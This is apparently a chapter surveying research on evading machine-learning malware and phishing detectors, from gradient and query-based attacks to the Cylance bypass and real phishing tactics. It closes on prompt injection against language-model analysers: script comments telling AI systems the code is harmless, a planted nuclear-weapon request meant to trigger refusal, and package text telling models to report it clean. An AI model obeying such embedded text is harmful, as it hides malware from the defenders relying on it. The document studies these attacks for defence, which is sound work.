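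The linear detectors missed almost all the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions, while the curved ones took more additions to evade. The neural networks misleadingly seemed much more robust, because their scores were almost flat around files they confidently classified as malicious, which left the search with hardly any gradient to follow. Each network turned a weighted sum h into a score g between 0 and 1 by the formula g = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), so its gradient contains the factor g × (1 − g). This factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999. When Biggio and colleagues made the attack also favour resemblance to known harmless files, it succeeded against the networks much more often.

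A failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust, because the search may have stalled far from a boundary that another method could reach. The attacker must also have the model itself, and the model must have a usable gradient, so gradient attacks cannot be used directly on the boosted trees in many malware detectors.

### Attacking a substitute

An outsider can instead train a substitute model on similar data, use full knowledge of the substitute to craft an input that evades it, and hope that the input also evades the real detector. The substitute can have smooth gradients even if the real detector does not. The attacker needs suitable data and a good idea of which features the detector uses, and can make the substitute more accurate by labelling the data with the real detector's verdicts.

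Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detectors had seen. Attacks built on these substitutes evaded the real detectors only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge. But the attacker knew the features and the type of model, and drew the 100 files from the same collection as the detectors' training data. An outsider who lacked any one of these advantages would probably do worse. Attacks can also fail to transfer for reasons the attacker cannot see. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, they usually failed to transfer when the inputs were uncorrelated.

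A recent example is Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, which concerns Windows malware. Their detector combined four models and sorted programs into malware and five kinds of harmless software, such as office and security tools. They trained a neural network to imitate it, then used the imitation to train a second network that chose which features to add to each malicious program. The attack never removed a feature. These are the shares of malware that the detector still recognised, averaged over 20 repetitions:

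| Features added | Chosen by the trained network | Most common in the imitated kind of software | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Without an attack, the detector recognised 87.5% of the malicious programs. Adding random features made almost no difference, so the result depends much more on which features the attack adds than on how many. With 20 added features, 99% of the programs that evaded detection also passed as the kind of harmless software the attack was imitating.

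The detector was a modest target, since it missed one in eight malicious programs before anyone altered them, and the whole dataset had only 3,799 programs. The result with 20 additions varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Dautartas and colleagues describe an attacker who has representative training data and knows the features but not the detector's internals. However, their substitute learned from the probabilities the detector assigned to its own training data, which an outsider would seldom have. The experiment therefore shows that an attack can succeed without knowledge of the detector's internals, but not how well someone with access only to the finished product would do.

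### Learning from the answers

An attacker can also work without any model, by changing the file itself and watching how the detector responds. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, did this with two PDF malware detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, published in 2012 and 2013. PDFrate is a random forest, and the team attacked an open-source reimplementation of it. Hidost has a curved boundary, and its developers designed it to resist evasion. Both were more than 99% accurate on ordinary test files.

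The simulated attacker could submit any number of files and see the score for each. The program made random changes to a malicious file and kept the versions that looked most promising, a method modelled on biological evolution. It ran each version in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to check that the changed file still behaved like the original. The team needed only a rough idea of the kind of feature the detectors used.

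The program found working evasions of both detectors for all 500 malicious files. On one desktop computer, this took just under six days for PDFrate (roughly 16 minutes per file) and about two days for Hidost (roughly 5 minutes per file). Most of this time went into checking that the files still worked. Both detectors relied on shortcut features that an attacker could change without changing the harm the file does.

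The 500 files came from a collection of 10,980. The team dropped most of the others because they showed no network activity in the sandbox, so there was no behaviour to compare. The team reasonably argues that real attackers would not have this problem, since they can test for whatever behaviour they want. Hidost had been highly accurate on test files, but it recognised only 502 of the 1,384 files that reached the last stage of selection, even before anyone had tried to make them evade it.

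Xu and colleagues then tested the files that had evaded each detector against the other. For 388 of the 500 originals, versions made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, but versions made to evade PDFrate evaded Hidost in only two cases. They attribute the difference to the detectors' features, because the changes needed to evade Hidost also altered much of what PDFrate measures, while the reverse was rarely true. An attacker with access to one detector may therefore be able to evade another without querying it, but not reliably.

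They thought that hiding the score might make their method infeasible. A year later, *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) showed that an attacker could succeed without the score. The attacker learned from the detector only whether it accepted or rejected a file, but could also test whether each altered file was still harmful. Dang, Huang and Chang combined these two yes-or-no answers into a measure of progress that replaced the missing score. With it, they also evaded both detectors with all 500 files.

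Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter by lowering their thresholds, and allowed at most 2,500 queries per file. The success rates at the strictest settings they tested were:

| Method | What the attacker sees | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Verdicts | 35% | 62% |
| Xu and colleagues | Scores | 26% | 50% |
| Random alteration with an efficient search | Verdicts | 5% | 8% |

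The method that could not see the detector's score did better. Dang and colleagues suspect this is because their measure also reflects how close a file is to breaking, while the score does not. The comparison may slightly understate what the score-based method can do, because they switched off its ability to reuse changes that had worked on earlier files. But it shows that keeping the score secret offers little protection by itself. Limiting the number of queries and lowering the threshold had a clear effect, at least on these methods.

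The researchers ran these experiments on their own computers, with no one monitoring the queries. In *Classifiers Under Attack*, a talk about the work with Xu and Qi, Evans (2017) also reported a test on a detector in use. Of 380 files, 179 (47.1%) got past the classifier that Gmail then used. This is less than half the success rate in the laboratory, but it shows that the weakness was not confined to research detectors.

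These PDF studies are now dated, since they tested early detectors on malicious files that exploited 2007 and 2009 flaws in PDF readers. But they still show that an attacker can evade a detector without knowing its weights, its training data or even its scores.

### The altered file must still work

The studies differ in what they altered, and this affects how much their success rates mean:

| Study | Access | What the attack altered | Check that the harm survived |
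|---|---|---|---|
| Lowd and Meek | Verdicts | Word features of mails | None, though each change had a cost |
| Biggio and colleagues | The model, or a substitute | Lists of features | None, though the attack could only add |
| Xu and colleagues | Scores | Real PDF files | Ran them in a sandbox |
| Dang and colleagues | Verdicts | Real PDF files | Ran them in a sandbox |
| Dautartas and colleagues | Features, data and a substitute | Lists of features, and ten real programs | None, though the attack could only add |

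A measurement by Dang and colleagues shows how much it matters whether an altered file still works. They altered a malicious PDF file in a series of random steps. On average, the file stopped doing harm after 42 steps, but the classifier Hidost did not accept it until after 60. An experimenter who checked only Hidost's verdict would have counted an evasion, even though the file was already harmless. Purely random alteration had to restart more than 1,000 times on average to find a working file that PDFrate accepted, and about 1,550 times to find one that Hidost accepted.

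Xu and colleagues also tried tools that look for malicious code in a file without confirming that it runs in a real PDF reader, but these tools approved many altered files that would not have worked as malware. The sandbox was slower but could confirm that an altered file still contacted the same internet addresses as the original. It checked only the behaviour that the researchers chose to record.

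The side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues describe can be large. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a single insertion of ordinary content changed 25 features and lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43. An attacker who could edit the list of features directly could have set each of the 25 separately, but someone editing a file has to accept all the changes an edit causes. Here the combined changes helped the attacker, but in another case some of the side effects could raise the score and cancel the benefit.

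The same gap can also make a detector look safer than it is. Hidost's developers had tested it against what they considered the strongest conceivable attack of its kind, and the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Xu and colleagues criticise such tests for working on features instead of files, and for assuming that attackers can only add material because removing it might break the file. Of their 2,859 files that evaded Hidost, 2,098 had material removed and still worked. The other 761 only had material added, so the restriction does not fully explain the earlier result, and the developers' attack was not the strongest possible.

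Dautartas and colleagues went beyond altering features and modified ten real malicious programs, making 50 additions to each. They submitted the original and altered versions to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 71 antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a program fell from 48.7 to 22.3. None of these engines was used to train the attack, so this is some evidence that it transfers to commercial products.

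The size of the effect is harder to interpret because some engines recognise known files by fixed patterns, which rebuilding a file can disrupt whatever is added. A comparison with randomly chosen additions would have separated the effect of rebuilding from that of the chosen additions, but the test on real programs did not include one. The researchers designed the alteration to leave each program's behaviour intact, but VirusTotal's counts don't show whether it did. At least 12 engines still flagged each altered program, so all ten would have failed a check that rejects a file if any engine flags it.

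## Do explanations help attackers as well as defenders?

Explanations can show an attacker which way to change an input, as can gradients, substitute models and a detector's own answers. Suppose the toy mail filter sent back each word's contribution with its verdict. The sender of a blocked scam containing "prize" and "urgent" would learn that these words added 2.0 and 1.5 to the score, but would learn nothing about "meeting", which isn't in the mail. If the filter sent back the gradient instead, the sender would learn all five weights, including the two negative ones.

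A counterfactual explanation helps an attacker even more directly, because it gives a similar input that the classifier labels the opposite way. A lender can use one to tell an applicant what to change. For the blocked scam, the explanation could be the same email with "meeting" added, which would already evade the filter.

Defenders can also use the same information. In *Blackbox Interpretability*, an RSA Conference talk, two Microsoft employees promised to show how attackers use explanation tools to find weak spots and how defenders can detect when attackers have done so.

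### Attributions as a guide to evasion

*Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared two attacks on Android malware detectors. The simulated attacker knew everything about one target, a boosted-tree detector, and nothing about the other, a set of 60 commercial antivirus engines. Both attacks changed the same number of features and then rebuilt the app. One chose features by their SHAP values, and the other by how often each feature occurred in malicious and harmless apps.

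| Malicious apps | Share the known detector caught | Average number of engines that flagged an app |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.9% | 33.7 |
| Changed by simple counts | 76.9% | 27.4 |
| Changed by SHAP credit | 14.4% | 23.3 |

SHAP made a large difference against the detector it explained. Against the commercial engines, simple counts achieved more than half of the effect, and SHAP let the attack evade about four more engines. Rebuilding the apps cannot explain those four, because both attacks involved rebuilding them. The paper reports that the altered apps bypassed 36.7 of the 60 engines on average, but about 26 of these had already missed the original apps.

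In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) used attributions to attack eight classifiers, seven for Windows malware and one for handwritten digits. Their attacker knew the features but not the model. A basic attack had already cut the classifiers' accuracy sharply, and using LIME or SHAP to choose the changes cut it by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. The additional drop ranged from 0.4 points for a neural network trained on *EMBER* to 29 points for boosted trees trained on the same data. Amich and Eshete altered only lists of features, so they did not test whether programs with those changes would still run.

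The target did not supply the explanations in either study. Sun and colleagues explained a detector that the attacker already had, and LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs. Turning off a company's explanation display therefore does not stop this kind of attack.

### Copying a model from its explanations

Explanations can also help an attacker build the substitute model. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which explanations helped someone copy a model or recover private data. In one, Milli and colleagues copied a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, but needed 1,000 when the queries returned only labels. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries roughly tenfold.

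Counterfactuals help attackers copy a classifier because each one marks a point close to the decision boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues used them to copy a classifier of census data, and after 1,000 queries the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of inputs. Later work recovered whole decision trees and random forests exactly, assuming that each counterfactual is the best one available in its neighbourhood. One study in the review, by Kuppa and Le-Khac, used security data and also found that counterfactuals produced better copies than verdicts alone.

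Ordinary attributions seem to reveal less. When Yan and colleagues added them to an attack that already used the model's predictions, the copy's accuracy rose by at most 1.25 points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. In another study, LIME and SHAP helped to copy simple models of tabular data but were useless for images when they assigned credit pixel by pixel. Oksuz and colleagues found no type of explanation that is always unsafe. They also caution that many studies changed the attack algorithm or the attacker's data along with the explanation, so their results overstate or understate the explanation's contribution. The unit of comparison is also uncertain, since one request for a SHAP explanation can make the service run its model many times.

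### Diagnosing an evasion

Amich and Eshete mainly wanted to help defenders understand why an evasion works. They altered inputs until a classifier got them wrong, used LIME or SHAP to explain the wrong classification, and checked whether the explanation attributed it to the features they had changed. They called an altered input highly correlated with its changes if, according to the explanation, more than half of those changes pushed the classifier towards the wrong classification.

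On average, 45% of the altered inputs fell short of this standard, and 36% of the changes appeared to push back towards the correct verdict. The averages hide a wide gap between datasets:

| Data | Classifiers | Altered inputs only loosely tied to their changes | Changes credited with pushing the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour of Windows programs | 5 | 33–67% | 33–61% |
| *EMBER*, measured without running the programs | 2 | 3–5% | 5–7% |
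| MNIST digits | 1 | 56% | 49% |

Amich and Eshete attribute the mismatches mainly to wasted effort by the attacker, though they accept that unstable explanations may account for some of them. But the changes were the only difference between the original and altered inputs, so together they must have caused the new classification. Even an explanation without errors can fail to show this combined effect.

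For example, the toy mail with five links and three prices passes only because of the prices, yet SHAP gives them no credit when it compares the mail with an empty one. If a sender had added the prices to evade the network, comparing the mail with the original would give them a SHAP value of −2, but a defender who encounters the mail in deployment does not have the original.

*How Does It Detect A Malicious App?* (2021) found the same effect in Android malware. Explanations of evasive apps also assigned importance to features the attacker had not changed, because the added features worked in combination with existing ones.

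Amich and Eshete's method has a similar limitation because it needs a list of what the attacker changed. A team can use it when attacking its own detector before release, but not to pick out an evasive file among the day's alerts. Amich and Eshete also warn that small changes to an input can alter its explanation without altering its classification, so an attacker might be able to distort the diagnosis as well.

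### Do evenly spread attributions mean a sturdier detector?

A defender may want to know which of several detectors is hardest to evade without simulating attacks on all of them. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether attributions could indicate this. If a detector relies on a few heavily weighted features, an attacker may need only a few changes to outweigh them, whereas each change should matter less if the detector spreads its reliance over many features.

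One of their two measures of evenness starts from F(k), the share of all credit, ignoring signs, that goes to the k features with the most credit. For m features,

E = 2 / (m − 1) × [ m − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(m)) ]

E is 0 if one feature has all the credit and 1 if all features have equal credit. Three features with credits of 2, 1 and 1 give F values of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so E is 0.75.

Melis and colleagues trained five kinds of detector on two collections of Android apps. They then simulated an attacker with full knowledge of the detector who could only add features, and measured how well each malicious app's score held up as the additions increased. These are the correlations between that robustness and the evenness of the app's integrated gradients, where 1 would be a perfect match:

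| Detector | Apps from 2010–2012 | Apps from 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Linear support vector machine with capped weights | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Evenness is strongly related to robustness for the curved detector, but for ridge regression on the newer apps it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in robustness (the correlation is 0.18, which is then squared). According to the paper's text, every result on the newer apps is significant at the 0.01 level, but its table lists this one only as p < 0.1. All four linear detectors also have weaker correlations on the newer apps, which are the better guide to current malware.

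The choice of attribution method matters too. With the plain gradient, one correlation between the evenness of attributions and robustness was −0.78 for the nonlinear detector, so more even attributions went with less robustness. In a linear detector, the gradient is the same for every app, so its evenness cannot distinguish one app from another.

Individual apps can be exceptions to the trend. In two examples from Melis and colleagues for the detector with capped weights, the app with an evenness of 0.73 needed 31 added features to evade detection, while the one with 0.63 needed 39. Evenness is quick to compute and may be useful for a first comparison of detectors. Melis and colleagues tested it only on yes-or-no features and against attackers who make few changes, and they do not claim that it works elsewhere.

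### What secrecy buys

A company that withholds explanations is still exposed, because an attacker can evade or copy a detector by watching its verdicts. Moritz Hardt and colleagues wrote in 2016 that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a classifier from its decisions.

Secrecy makes an attack more expensive. If copying a model takes 1,000 queries instead of 10, the attacker has to pay for the extra queries and the defender has more chances to notice the attack. The benefit depends on whether anyone monitors the queries, and an attacker who owns a copy of the product can query it unobserved.

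One intermediate option is to give explanations that are true but reveal little. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes a method for doing this with models made of if-then rules. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with an income below $5,000. It can tell a 19-year-old applicant that it refuses people who have an income below $5,000 and are 20 or younger. This is true, since the bank refuses every such person, but it hides the fact that age makes no difference. The method adds a limited number of such conditions, chosen so that the explanation covers as few people in the training data as possible.

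Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets with simulated attackers who could make 2,000 queries. On two of the datasets, attackers usually built worse copies of the model than when they saw its actual rules, and sometimes did hardly better than with no explanation. On the third, the benefit was less clear. However, the added conditions can mislead honest readers. The 19-year-old might reasonably conclude that waiting two years would help.

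Honest people need explanations to check that the data are correct, appeal against a decision and improve their position, as Zhong and colleagues note. They also point out that US law entitles people refused credit to specific reasons. A software developer whose program a detector wrongly flags has much the same needs. Secrecy also hinders auditors. Jacobs and colleagues could look for shortcut features only in models whose code and data were public. A vendor that keeps its detector secret prevents outside auditors from finding such faults, though attackers may still find them by trial and error.

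### When people adapt to a rule they cannot see

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better result. Most of this work assumes that the subjects know the classifier's rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when they have to guess it from other people's results.

Suppose a bank gives each loan applicant a credit score x, and exactly those with x ≥ 0 would repay. Every applicant can raise their score by up to 2 points, for instance by opening extra accounts, and thinks a loan is worth that effort. If the bank knows this, it can set its threshold at 2. Applicants who would repay can then reach the threshold and the others cannot, so the bank makes no mistakes.

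Now suppose the bank hides the threshold and applicants estimate it at 1.9. Those with scores from 0 to 1.9 raise them only to 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 think they have already done enough. Because of this error of 0.1, the bank refuses everyone with a score between 0 and 2, although all of them would repay. A guess of 2.1 would do much less damage, because only applicants with scores between 0 and 0.1 would give up.

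Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the bank's error rate when the rule is hidden minus its error rate when the rule is public. Let E be the share of people whose result depends on whether they know the rule. Secrecy can correct a decision only where the public rule would have been wrong, so it corrects at most err(public) of all decisions and spoils the rest of E. It follows that

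price of opacity ≥ E − 2 × err(public)

Secrecy makes the bank less accurate whenever E is more than twice the public rule's error rate. When E is smaller, secrecy can improve the bank's accuracy.

In a simulation on about 20,000 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, hiding the approval rule raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, the hidden rule refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom an open rule would have approved. People with few contacts on the site's social network had fewer decisions to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which unequal access to such information leads to unfair results between groups.

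*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers a rule that changes over time. People cannot see the current version, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, in which each version counts γ times as much as the one after it. Depending on the setting, secrecy multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes in the worst case either by a factor on the order of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, or by the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same. These results apply to rules without randomness, where some fixed rule would make no mistakes.

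In theory, hiding a rule can also help by making it harder for an adversary to pick the cases most likely to cause mistakes, as *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) notes. But the paper also shows that a decision-maker who randomises can do better by revealing the random choices, because its interests partly coincide with those of the people it judges.

These interests coincide much less in malware detection. In the model of Ghalme and colleagues, secrecy changes results only for people who would have passed under an open rule, and it makes them fail. This is bad for a bank if most of them are creditworthy. If most of those who adapt to a detector are attackers, the same effect stops harmful files, and the price of opacity is negative. The theory therefore gives little reason to publish a malware detector's boundary, but a better reason to tell honest developers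 and senders of bulk mail how to avoid false alarms, because they also adapt and are harmed when they guess wrong.

### Analysts and the public

How much an explanation reveals depends on who receives it. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish explanations that a service returns to anyone who asks from those that leak from an organisation's files. The two kinds need different protection.

An attacker can see a chart in an analyst's alert software only through a leak, a break-in or a dishonest employee. Withholding the chart from the analyst would not stop attackers who compute their own explanations. The usual safeguards for sensitive records apply, such as restricted access, encryption, audit logs and deletion after a set time. They also protect the people whose data the detector examined, because an explanation can reveal that data. In one of the 25 studies in the review, Luo and colleagues reconstructed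 private inputs from the Shapley values that commercial machine-learning services returned. A surrogate tree of the whole detector needs particular care because no one can withdraw it or limit its use once it is released.

An explanation is much riskier when a public service returns it with every verdict, because an attacker can choose the inputs. Limiting queries helps, but less so as each answer becomes more informative. A hundred requests may look like ordinary use, and an attacker can spread them over several accounts. Adding noise is not dependable either. In one test, it changed the copied model's accuracy by less than a percentage point.

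## What has evasion looked like outside the laboratory?

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced that they could get most malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network. They did this without following gradients, training a substitute model or running an automated search. The work took them about a week, including the write-up, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

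### A network that favoured a game

Ashkenazy and Zini had bought the product as ordinary customers. Their copy contained the trained model, so they had white-box access without breaking into the company's systems. The product scored each file from −1,000 for the most harmful to 1,000 for the most harmless, the reverse of the toy mail filter's scale.

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a separate list of exceptions that could override the network's verdicts. The list covered a few dozen families of programs, including a popular online game. Ashkenazy and Zini guessed that Cylance had added the list to correct wrong verdicts. They did not try to make malware match the game's entry, because a match depended on thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. But they suspected that Cylance had also retrained the network to accept the game, and that the network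 had learned to treat the game's text as a sign that a file was harmless.

They tested this by adding text from the game to malicious files without changing the malicious code. The score of one well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to 999. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, went from −1,000 to 545. The researchers also ran altered files on virtual computers with the product switched on, and the product did not stop the files. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that in learning what good files look like, "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

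The game's text was a shortcut feature that anyone could add, like the word "meeting" in the toy filter.

### How often it worked

Skylight Cyber reported evading detection with all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019, and with up to 340 (88.5%) of a larger set of 384 malicious files. For the larger set, Vice reported about 84% and SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* over 83%. These figures probably come from successive versions of one experiment, since Skylight Cyber improved its result after the first attempt.

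The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on security flaws with US government sponsorship, recorded two success rates for the bypass in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The reported rate was about 85%, while Cylance's internal tests found 50%. Neither the note nor the press reports describe Cylance's test files, so there is no way to tell whether the company used harder malware, a different version of the attack or a stricter definition of success.

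The company also disputed the word "universal". In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, it said the technique got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. Permeh said the product also had signatures and fixed rules, although the network took precedence. The virtual-computer test is evidence against the company's account, but Skylight Cyber did not report how many files it ran that way.

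CERT/CC judged that an attacker would need little effort at either success rate. If the company's 50% was right and an attacker had five malicious programs, each with an independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. An attacker with a copy of the product does not have to rely on chance, because they can check each file before sending it.

### The fix, and why CERT/CC expected no easy solution

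Cylance began distributing a fix on July 21, three days after the announcement. The company added controls to the feature-extraction software to detect manipulation and keep it from affecting the score. It changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight in a verdict. It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The company said it had fully fixed the problem. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the particular text that Skylight Cyber had used and to make similar attacks more work, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It saw the flaw as an example of a weakness common to machine learning, because researchers had already fooled similar networks in face recognition and self-driving car vision systems.

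This was an argument by analogy, and CERT/CC acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether file structure makes deception harder. Xu and colleagues had provided some three years earlier, when they evaded two PDF detectors with working files. In a separate note, CERT/CC states that an adversary who can interact with a network trained in the usual way can always fool it. That claim is too strong when the attacker can make only limited changes. For example, a sender who can only add words to an email containing "prize", "award" and "urgent" cannot get it past the toy filter.

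Ashkenazy told Vice that the network favoured games because it had been raising false alarms about them, so retraining it without bringing those alarms back "can't be that simple". But Permeh expected retraining to be quick. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on the home edition of the product. The company had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not check this.

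### What a reader of the model could have noticed

The list of exceptions was the easiest part of the detector to read. Before release, a reviewer could have asked what the network had learned from the correction for each program on the list, and whether someone could use that correction to get other files past the detector. Ashkenazy and Zini, outsiders who said they were not AI experts, asked roughly this question.

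A reviewer could also have sorted the features by who controls them. Anyone can add text to a file, but changing how a program is organised takes work specific to that program. For a linear filter, the reviewer could then have added up the weights of all the features that count towards harmlessness and that an outsider can add. In the toy filter these weights total 1.8, so any flagged mail that scores no more than 1.8 above the threshold could get past the filter.

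The network turned each file into 7,000 numbers and passed them through two layers of intermediate values before computing the score. The effect of a piece of text therefore depended on the rest of the file, so the score could not be calculated by adding up a fixed contribution from each piece. The model also stored the text it looked for as numerical codes, and someone reading those codes would not have recognised that any of the text was connected to a game.

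Reading could therefore have raised the suspicion, but only an experiment could confirm it. Cylance's engineers could have run that experiment without understanding the weights, by combining malware with material from programs on their own list and watching the score. Jacobs and colleagues also tested suspected shortcuts on the model itself.

### What attackers do to phishing pages

Skylight Cyber's attack was the work of researchers, so it does not show what criminals do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given low priority to defences against more elaborate attacks.

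In a paper presented in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites, which imitate the pages of known brands to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing pages fell so close to the detector's decision boundary that experts had to judge them by hand.

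The vast majority of these phishing pages were unlike anything in the training data, so many of them may be ordinary misses rather than evasions. In a small subset of the others, the team found decades-old tricks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of such pages at 100 and mentions blurred logos and patterned backgrounds among the tricks.

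Yuan and colleagues call the 9,000 pages false negatives, meaning harmful pages that the detector passed, while the 2023 presentation calls them uncertain cases. A page that the detector refers to an expert has not evaded the whole system, so 9,000 is better read as the number of pages the detector had trouble classifying in a month than as the number that reached victims.

Newer and larger collections of phishing pages also contain many simple changes. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested detectors, which compare a page's appearance with that of known brands, on about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. The detectors did markedly worse on these pages than on the curated collections their developers had used. Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had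 a recoloured logo or no logo, and others lacked the login form that one step of a detector depends on.

Another group resembled harmless logos or pages in feature space. This resemblance does not show that anyone computed it, because a designer who redraws a logo by eye can produce it by accident.

Phishing pages can still evade detectors that rely on logos by leaving the logo out. *TraceScope* (2026), which presents a competing detector, reports that logo-based detectors caught between almost none and 12% of the phishing pages without a logo, while the new system caught 56%. A logo-matching detector has nothing to compare on such a page, so the attacker doesn't need to search for its decision boundary.

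To do harm, a phishing page that gets past a detector must still fool a person. Yuan and colleagues showed 235 people legitimate pages mixed with unaltered phishing pages, and showed another 235 people legitimate pages mixed with phishing pages that had got past a detector. Three of the four kinds of alteration the researchers made themselves fooled people about as well as unaltered phishing did. Pages with added typing errors were easier to spot.

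Participants also recognized the real evasive pages from July 2022 as phishing more often than the unaltered phishing pages. This suggests that some evasions fool fewer people, but the comparison is loose because the unaltered pages came from a collection published in 2018 and were not earlier versions of the same pages. All participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people are at home.

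Savings in time and money may explain why attackers prefer simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, and an attacker who is paid for results might well prefer the faster method even though it takes more queries. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

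The attacker's access also matters. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, citing earlier work by Apruzzese rather than a new search. It argues that outsiders cannot see the gradients of a deployed network detector and that such systems are not built to answer outsiders' queries. This argument does not extend to an antivirus product that anyone can buy, though even there Ashkenazy and Zini found it easier to guess and test.

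The 2023 presentation ends on a cautious answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Text addressed to the detector

Some newer detectors are language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Software extracts the readable text from a suspicious file and passes it to the model, which gives a verdict or answers an analyst's questions. Malware authors have started to put sentences aimed at the model into their files. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a language model treats text as an instruction when it should only examine it.

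*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports on 84 such samples from four malware families, collected by Cisco's threat research group, Cisco Talos, from January 2025 to July 2026. The earliest is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It begins with a comment telling AI systems that the script is harmless and describing a purpose that nothing in the code serves. Over the following 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread is not evidence that it works.

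In tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of model runs. This figure cannot be converted into the share of files that would get past a complete security product with other checks.

*GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a case from September 2026 in which UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used a script in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script installs a program that brings in further malware. A comment in the script contains a request for help building a nuclear weapon, which has no effect when the script runs. ESET infers that the group wanted an AI model analyzing the script to refuse the request and stop reading before it reached the malicious code.

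No public report shows this worked. ESET names no product that the comment fooled, and BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), a short news item, notes that public reporting identifies none. Because a refusal is not a verdict of "harmless", it helps the attacker only if the surrounding software then lets the file through or nobody follows up.

ESET also describes attempts to hide malicious code in packages that programmers download and build into their own software. One package contained instructions for any model reading it to report the package as clean. Another contained so much repeated text that a model might reach its input limit before the harmful part. GuardBreaker is stronger evidence of criminal use than most samples because it comes from an attack on a real target.

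### Visible to a person, hard to predict in a model

A sentence can influence a language model only if the model receives it as readable text, so Fetterman concludes that defenders can always detect the technique. A person who opens the script sees the comment and can usually tell at once what it is for. An analyst could not have done the same with the text in the Cylance case, because lines from a game look out of place in a hacking tool but don't reveal an intention to deceive.

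The effect on the model is much harder to foresee. Let f be the probability that a model calls a file harmful, q the analyst's question, z the rest of the file and s the added sentence. The effect of the sentence is

f(q, z, s) − f(q, z)

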